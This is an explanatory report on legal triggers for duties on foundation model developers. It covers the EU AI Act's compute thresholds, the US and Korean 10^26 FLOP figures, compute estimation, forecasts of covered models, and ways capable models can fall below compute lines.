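# Criteria for assigning legal duties to foundation model developers: scale, mode of release and risk

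## Foundation models, developers' duties and the features that can trigger them

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, from translation to writing software. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 are examples. Several governments have placed, or tried to place, legal duties on the developers of such models, and they usually ask more of some developers than of others. Such a law needs a trigger, which is a feature of the model or its developer that brings a duty into force. If that feature is a quantity, the law also needs a threshold, the value at which the duty begins.

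The definition of a foundation model does little to distinguish between developers. Oxera's consultancy paper *The economic opportunities of open foundation models for Europe* (2023) quotes the usual academic definition, which requires broad training data and a model that others can adapt to a "wide range of downstream tasks". The European Parliament's 2023 draft added "generality of output" as a design aim, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The EU's final AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, and calls the developer the "provider". None of this wording sets a numerical threshold, so it can cover a university's modest language model as well as the largest commercial systems.

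### From the developer to the user

Several parties stand between the developer and the public. A host makes the model available, either by offering its files for download or by running it on its own servers and selling access. An application builder puts the model inside a product. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model or product in its own work, such as an employer that screens job applications with it. A user is the person who interacts with the model or product. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains and hosts its models and builds ChatGPT on them. Duolingo depends on GPT-4, according to Bommasani's *Drawing Lines* (2023), a post for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, but its language learners may never deal with OpenAI.

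Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* gives the main reason for placing duties at the top of this chain, even though the harm happens at the bottom. Some flaws arise while the developer is training the model, and a small firm that builds on the finished product may have no means of fixing them. But even Heim and Koessler (2024), who want special scrutiny for the largest models, accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that discrimination in hiring or education also needs rules for the application, because so much depends on how an employer or a school uses the tool.

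### Modes of release

Bommasani gives four examples of how differently developers release models. Google kept Gopher entirely to itself. OpenAI offers GPT-4 through a programming interface, so customers can send requests and get answers without holding the model. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, under a licence that forbids some uses. The developers of Pythia released their model under an open-source licence, together with its training data. A developer can also take an intermediate approach by opening a model in stages or giving selected outsiders a particular kind of access for a particular purpose.

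Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with the skill and hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies or monitor their use. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) think that releasing weights tends to increase both the benefits and the harms of a model, though not always by the same amount. They add that a closed model loses much of its supposed safety advantage if its developer doesn't monitor use or enforce its own terms. The mode of release therefore affects which duties a legislator can feasibly impose. A developer can test an open-weight model before release just as it would a closed one, but it cannot cut off an abusive user afterwards.

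Some models near the frontier are open-weight. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the most capable open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

"Open source" is a risky term to use in a statute on foundation models. In ordinary software, it describes a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the code for nearly any purpose, but many downloadable models have more restrictive licences. A programmer also cannot read a model's weights the way one reads source code. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) still describes the term's meaning in AI as unresolved and says that a proposed Open Source AI Definition failed to win support. *Open-source artificial intelligence* counts only a few large language models released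 with their weights, data and code since late 2022, including Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025.

### What a law can ask of a developer

Six kinds of duty recur in the proposals and statutes. The research centre Stanford CRFM (2023) listed most of them in a text for the EU's negotiators.

- Disclosure: the developer publishes facts about the model, such as the computing power it used and a summary of the training data.
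- Evaluation before release: the developer has testers attack the model, a practice called red-teaming, and sends the results to a regulator.
- Security of weights: the developer restricts access to the servers that hold the model, so that a thief cannot copy it.
- Incident reporting: the developer tells a public authority when its model has contributed to serious harm.
- Risk frameworks: the developer writes down how it will identify and handle catastrophic risks. Under California's SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, this falls only on "large frontier developers".
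- Outside audit: the developer gives independent auditors, whom the regulator has approved, enough access to check the model for themselves.

These duties differ a good deal in cost. Stanford CRFM reviewed each item on its own disclosure list and judged that most would cost little, since a company already knows how much computing power it bought and where it sells its model. Describing the data and its sources would cost somewhat more. The estimate excludes legal fees, a sizeable omission for companies facing copyright suits, and the centre said it could not confidently estimate the cost of heavier duties such as audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that incident reporting costs a developer money only when something goes wrong, though the government has to keep staff who can read the reports.

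The duties also differed in how ready they were for legislation. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the question in summer 2023, thought governments could immediately require developers to register large models and report basic facts about them. They considered security requirements the next most ready, because standards for ordinary software would carry over. They thought it premature to write model evaluations into law, since experts had not agreed on a set of tests, and preferred that developers first report any tests they already ran. Two years later, the California report still called for basic clarity about outside evaluations, including how long evaluators had with the model and whether the developer paid them.

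The duties also apply at different times. Security has to start during training, evaluation comes between training and release, and incidents mostly happen once people are using the model. A trigger that a developer can observe only after release therefore comes too late for security and evaluation, even if it suits other duties.

### Four families of trigger

Bommasani sorts the possible triggers into four groups: properties of the developer, resources spent on the model, evaluations of the model, and the model's effect on society. The California report uses the same groups and matches each with a precedent from another field of law.

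| Family | Possible measure | When the developer can know it | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the developer | Employees, revenue | Before training | US workplace rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Resources spent | Training compute, money, data | Before training, as an estimate | US clean-air permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of pollutants a year |
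| Evaluation of the model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| Effect on society | Users, dependent applications | After release | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Of the features in the resources family, legislators have used training compute most. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and legislators count it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

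Bommasani rejected developer properties as a basis for assigning duties, because young companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were building some of the most influential models, while a large corporation might train one only for a narrow purpose. He warned against using compute on its own and thought evaluations were promising but immature. He would ideally have used a model's effect on society, but conceded that nobody had the means to measure it. The California report, written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, also disfavors developer size as a criterion. But according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report calls compute perhaps the "most attractive option". The two documents mostly agree about the facts but differ in how much weight to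 give a measure that regulators can use now.

Mode of release is not one of the four. Bommasani treats it as a complication that any scheme has to allow for, alongside the kind of input and output a model handles. That seems right, since openness is a decision about a model and can change while the model stays the same. But a legislature could still make that decision a trigger in its own right, as some of the parties to the EU negotiations asked.

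Within each family, the cutoff can either move with the field or stay fixed. Toner and Fist illustrate this choice with two meanings of "frontier". If it means the most advanced models of the day, the rules stop covering older models as new ones overtake them. If it means any model above some level of danger, the number of covered models only grows. They leaned towards the moving cutoff, arguing that governments most need to learn about the models that are least understood.

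### Testing a trigger

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful features, which can serve as a test for any trigger: whether it tracks harm, whether anyone can measure it, whether the developer can know it before release, whether an outsider can verify it, whether a developer can game it, and how much it costs. They drew up the list while arguing for compute, so it is unsurprising that compute does well on it. However, the California report, which considers thresholds in general, uses similar criteria, starting with whether the measure fits the purpose of the rule, then when people can determine it, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

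Which features track harm depends on the harm a legislature wants to address. Test results suit a rule against misuse of a particular ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The number of users suits a rule about the disruption that follows when much of an economy relies on one model. If the aim is only to reduce paperwork for startups, revenue or headcount is adequate, even if both are flawed indicators of danger.

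Developers need to know early whether they have crossed a threshold, because some duties concern work done before deployment. The California report gives the example of rules on how a developer handles its training data, which make little sense if the developer learns only after deployment that they apply. Companies also cannot plan for duties that are triggered late, although Bommasani suggests a grace period as a partial remedy.

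A law can fail if outsiders cannot verify which developers it covers. The California report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance". Outsiders can rerun many evaluations, but they can check compute only with some view of the machines a developer used, and they may have no way to check the size of a data set.

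Toner and Fist warn that developers could game a compute threshold much as bank customers game reporting rules. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so customers who want to avoid attention split large payments into smaller ones. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model, whereas one could lower its score on a specific benchmark with little real loss of ability. That answers the concern about developers who train with less compute, but not Toner and Fist's greater worry, that a developer could use just as much and find a creative way to account for it.

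The cost of a trigger depends on how expensive it is to measure and on which developers end up carrying the duty. On the second point, a trigger works well if it uses a measure that rises with a developer's resources, so that the duty does not fall on students and small firms.

A feature that does well on one of the six questions can do badly on another. The number of applications that depend on a model is closely related to harm, but it is known too late to influence training. Compute is available early, though several steps separate it from any injury. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also expects every threshold to become obsolete eventually and wants regulators to have a quick, regular way of changing it.

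### The 2023 dispute over the EU AI Act

These choices became a political fight in 2023, when the EU's institutions were negotiating the AI Act. On 14 June the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Article 28b of that position, reprinted in the advocacy group KEI's *New EU AI legislation*, had no threshold. It would have required every provider of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, govern its training data, involve independent experts in evaluation, write technical documentation and register the model in an EU database. These duties would have applied whether the model was built into a product, offered as a service or "provided under free and open source licences". The position did contain exemptions for open-source AI components, according to the Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, but the wording of Article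 28b excluded foundation models from them.

In early October the European Commission suggested two tiers of duties for foundation models, which Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) traced to a verbal proposal in the talks. Spain, which held the presidency of the Council (the body of member governments), then suggested three tiers: transparency for all foundation models, further duties for "very capable" ones as measured by compute, and separate duties for systems with many business or retail users. The Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models after the negotiating session of 24 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*.

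Part of European industry objected to the measures themselves. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic joined, denied that compute correlates with capability at all. This goes too far, since even Toner and Fist, who doubt that compute thresholds are enough on their own, call compute strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model. Bommasani accepts that compute robustly predicts how well language models do on their training objective, but not that it always predicts the capabilities that matter to society, and he does not think it has been shown to predict risk or social effect. The Forum proposed basing duties on openness instead. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have few duties beyond the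 basic ones, while one that withheld these would face outside red-teaming before it entered the market and independent audits afterwards.

In November France, Germany and Italy went further and opposed tiers altogether. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish model cards describing a model's abilities and limits, with no sanctions at first. Their joint paper, seen by Reuters and reported in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), located the risk in applications rather than in the technology. The French developer Mistral was complaining loudly about compliance costs at the time. Stanford CRFM, which proposed its own two-tier compromise, noted that smaller companies, represented by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, did want requirements on foundation models. Firms that build on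 other companies' models have an interest in placing duties on the developers of those models.

A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day the Spanish presidency circulated a new draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It kept some duties for all general-purpose models and added more for those with "systemic risk". The law would presume that a model had systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if its provider had made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers could argue that their model was an exception, and the authorities could designate models that met neither threshold. The presidency also asked governments whether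 they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk.

The final Act kept most of this structure but changed the numerical thresholds. It sets the compute presumption at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the November figure, and moves the threshold of 10,000 business users to an annex of criteria that the Commission may weigh when it designates a model. It also exempts open models without systemic risk from some of the transparency duties.

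## Training compute as a trigger: how it is counted and whom it catches

To apply the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer has to work out how much compute it used to train its model. The developer can estimate this quite easily because it depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data, though nobody can determine it by inspecting the finished model.

### The arithmetic

For large language models, the standard estimate is:

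C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each piece of text. D is the number of training tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and a developer that trains on the same text twice counts it twice. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

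For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third below the EU threshold. By the same formula, training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. If such a model had 600 billion parameters but used 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who put the full 600 billion into the formula would get 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was over the threshold.

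A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods. In one example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, that is about 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need around 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 in a week.

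Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, so a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. One of the Commission's reference models has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

### The EU's two thresholds

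The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold, so the Commission offers a rule of thumb. It regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters, a size the Act's preamble mentions, typically takes about that much compute. The rule has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because its abilities are so narrow.

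The higher threshold, set in the Act itself, is 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies any model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and cyberattack. A provider can contest the presumption.

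A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well ahead of a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must still keep counting. The Commission treats all the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model could enter the market under the threshold and cross it after further training.

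Deciding which compute to count is harder than the formula makes it look, because developers do a great deal of computing outside the main training run. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Included in the EU total | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
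| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

The row about parent models leaves a sizeable gap. A developer can train one model with a huge amount of compute, use it to teach a smaller one, and exclude the first model's training compute from the second model's total.

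The Commission also allows estimates to be off by up to 30% either way, provided the developer documents its assumptions. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be over the threshold without knowing it. Few models will fall this close to the threshold, and Heim and Koessler think the details of measurement matter little as long as the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold each year.

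Heim and Koessler object to including fine-tuning. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns the main training run, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recounting each time would be a nuisance. This practical objection is a good one, but the argument that fine-tuning is too small to matter depends on how developers worked in 2024, and it weakens as they put more compute into the later stages of training. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They would deal with this by setting the threshold lower and evaluating the improved model.

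The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the guidelines, the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026.

### Where 10^26 came from

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the first compute threshold for AI models to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about planned training runs, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of any red-teaming. The order did not require them to do red-teaming, but a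 developer with no results to share would have looked careless.

No one has measured a jump in danger at either the EU's threshold of 10^25 or the American threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler attribute the difference to which models each government wanted to cover. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the American order was aimed at the next generation. The EU's threshold covered models that already existed. Inflection-2 had officially passed 10^25, and outside estimates also put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it.

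President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but other lawmakers had already adopted its threshold. California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, used 10^26. The version that Governor Newsom vetoed added a second condition, that the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration used 10^26 in its AI Diffusion Framework to decide which models to subject to new controls. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now combine the figure with a test of the developer's revenue.

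South Korea also uses 10^26. Its AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives that figure for "large-scale advanced AI systems". The guide also lists two other criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, so passing the compute threshold may not be enough by itself. Companies that operate such systems may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government has promised to hold off on most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

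Between 22 June and 3 August, members of South Korea's parliament introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill would let the state designate models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. None of the changes 안 describes concerns the compute threshold.

Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025, when the decree was still a draft, that the Korean figure came from a US national security memorandum and that no model yet met the standard. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. The discrepancy may be because the Korean government was counting only confirmed figures, or applying its other criteria too.

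### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler base their case mainly on scaling laws. Researchers have found that as developers use more compute, a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting data, falls in a regular way. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and it is also likely to attract more users, so its failures can harm more people. Compute is therefore a rough early sign of both kinds of danger.

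A developer also knows its compute early enough to arrange tighter security before there is anything to steal.

Outside verification would rely on the companies that own the data centres. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or its training data. This works as long as developers train on large clusters belonging to a few companies. Toner and Fist worry that heavy regulation of those clusters would push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be much harder for a government to monitor. They therefore favour light duties on cloud providers, such as checking the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute.

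Finally, a compute threshold exempts most small developers without requiring a definition of "small". Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. The full cost of developing such a model is higher, because these estimates leave out salaries and earlier experiments and assume a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic.

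Some of the companies that compute thresholds would cover have supported them. Pistillo and colleagues quote Microsoft's suggestion in 2023 that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", and note that OpenAI's leaders had proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute. They add that even where no statute mentions compute, a judge might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

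### A filter for closer scrutiny

The argument from scaling laws is vulnerable because it relies on three correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of them is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others ability seems to jump suddenly while loss improves smoothly. The correlation between capability and risk is probably the weakest, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The AI researcher Sara Hooker has argued that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of the first criticism but think it doesn't address the purpose they propose for the threshold.

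A training compute threshold serves to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. One proposed rule is that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and more provisional the duty should be. Under this rule, passing the threshold is enough reason to make a developer notify the government, test its model and assess the risks, but the test results should determine which safeguards the developer must install permanently. The proposal makes an exception for a few precautions, such as strong security during training, but would let a developer relax these if the model turned out to be harmless.

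American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

Executive Order 14110 fitted this model well, since it mostly required developers to report information. The EU AI Act fits it less neatly. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to reduce systemic risks as well as study them, so the compute figure seems to trigger mitigation directly. Heim and Koessler answer that the EU's codes of practice, which spell out the duties in detail, can vary the required safeguards according to what evaluations find. On that reading, the compute threshold determines only which providers have to look for problems.

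Their argument also implies that many duties should not depend on compute. A small model can infringe copyright or leak personal data just as a large one can, so rules on copyright and data protection should cover every general-purpose model.

It is unclear how well the order's lower threshold for biology would work. A compute threshold relies on compute being a good predictor of capability, but researchers have not established reliable scaling laws for specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the structure of proteins, and data quality matters much more for them. These tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many laboratories could reach any threshold low enough to cover them.

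### How many models

A compute threshold is a useful filter only if most models fall below it, and forecasts suggest that far more models will exceed both thresholds by the end of the decade. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and that two had passed 10^26. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). Both ranges are 90% intervals.

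Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total computing power for AI. An earlier analysis, based on chip supply and use, estimated that it was growing 3.4-fold a year, while past growth in training compute suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would be used to train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying quantities such as the share of each year's training compute used for the single largest model.

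The table gives their median forecasts, with the 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals. The last column counts only each year's new models whose training compute is within a factor of ten of that of the largest model to date.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models near the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
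| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

As a check, Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, and the real counts fell inside their intervals every time. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

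Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run. It assumed that investment in the biggest computing cluster would keep growing about threefold a year and reach $200 billion by 2030, and combined this with trends in chip prices and the length of training runs. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release and how their training compute would compare with that of the largest run. In the median scenario, there are about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

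The range around that last figure is wide. If investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only a few developers keep up with the leaders, Epoch AI expects 61 models above 10^26 by 2030. If investors become convinced that AI is about to automate much of the economy and put $1 trillion into a single cluster, it expects 528.

The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, at 24 and 30 models, but differ widely for the end of 2027, at 47 and 80. Their agreement for 2026 is only modest evidence that they are accurate, since both use the same Epoch AI database of notable models. That database omits many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. As the largest models move further beyond 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, models at those levels will be less likely to count as notable, and the forecasts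 will tend to undercount them.

The forecasts also do not translate directly into a regulator's caseload. Some of the models will never be available in the EU, and it is unclear whether the AI Act treats every video generator as general-purpose. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model may acquire duties, and neither forecast includes them. Epoch AI, for instance, counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

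### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold catches more models each year mainly because training runs keep growing. If the compute used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that only the leading developers can reach today will be a tenth of their level in about a year and a half. By then their competitors will be crossing it too. Falling compute prices also bring the threshold within reach of companies with smaller budgets. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP, a frontier level of training compute in 2025, to be average for a notable model in 2030.

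The number of models that cross the threshold each year grows, as does the running total. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 32 models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and about 48 in 2028. A regulator that hires only enough staff for the 2026 group will be short-staffed by 2028.

The alternative is a moving cutoff, which Toner and Fist favoured for learning about the newest models. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's compute would reduce that to between six and eight.

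A moving threshold would give a regulator an attractively steady workload, but it has problems. Developers could no longer be sure before a long training run whether the rules would apply, since the answer might depend on what a competitor released in the meantime. If one company trained a model with twenty times the compute of any other, all its rivals would drop out of coverage, although their models would be as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. A moving threshold may help regulators learn about new models, but it is hard to defend for a duty such as protecting weights from theft, because a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a larger one appears.

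EU law mixes the two approaches. The threshold in Article 51(2) is a fixed number, but it stands in for capabilities that match "the most advanced models", and the Commission says it expects that level to change over time. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold. Heim and Koessler read the definition to mean that the Commission should raise it from 10^25 as the field advances. If the threshold stays the same, the presumption will cover more and more models that are far from the most advanced, and their providers will have good grounds for contesting it.

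Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that this efficiency improves 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. A developer could therefore match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about four years at the slower rate, or in less than a year and a half at the faster one.

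## Capable models below the compute line

A compute threshold works as a filter only if the models below it are less capable than those above it. That was roughly true when the EU was drafting the AI Act, because most developers trained their models in much the same way. In an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 90 to 99% of training compute in those years. Developers have since found other ways to make a model more capable, several of which add little or nothing to the compute counted toward a legal threshold.

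### Better algorithms

A developer can reach the same result with fewer operations through algorithmic improvements, such as filtering its training data more carefully or changing the network's design. The standard compute formula does not measure how much the model learns from each token.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one capability scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP to train today will take C₀ / 6^t in t years. The table applies this rate to a capability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

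| Years later | Compute needed for the same capability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 8.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The compute needed for the capability falls below 10^26 after about seven months and below 10^25 after about 23. A tenfold fall takes around 15 months, so lowering a legal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds about 15 months of coverage for any given capability. The sixfold figure is slightly above the range of estimates in Epoch AI's forecast, and it is an average over many tests. The compute needed for one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could fall faster or slower, and safety laws usually address a few particular skills.

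A legislature would have to lower the compute threshold sixfold every year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it four- to fivefold every year to keep covering only the leading developers, whose training runs grow at that rate. After one year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 24 to 30. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but these reviews can't help much until the legislature decides which goal it is pursuing.

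Epoch AI doubts that updating the compute threshold from time to time is enough, because developers have changed the stages of training as well as improving pretraining. It thinks policymakers could manage with such updates if better pretraining were the only change.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train most leading models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success.

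The early gains from reasoning training were large for the compute involved. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a later model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. It thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining.

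Some of o1's advantage comes from the extra time it spends on each answer, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek saw a similar jump within a single training run. Its R1-Zero model solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

A developer could pretrain a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, use a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning, and finish at 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would still fall below the law's 10^26 threshold, along with far weaker models that had no such training. Including reinforcement learning in the total doesn't solve this, because the total weights every operation equally.

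The gap is even clearer with OpenAI's o3. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, its pretraining loss was about the same as GPT-4o's, yet it had a capability score of 149 to GPT-4o's 127. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own capability index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when the leading labs turned to reasoning models. That timing is consistent with reasoning models having caused the acceleration, though much else changed in those years.

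The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning may not stay small. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. That would push some models over a threshold they would otherwise have stayed under. It would also make the total harder to interpret, because two models could have the same total but very different splits between training stages.

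### Learning from a stronger model

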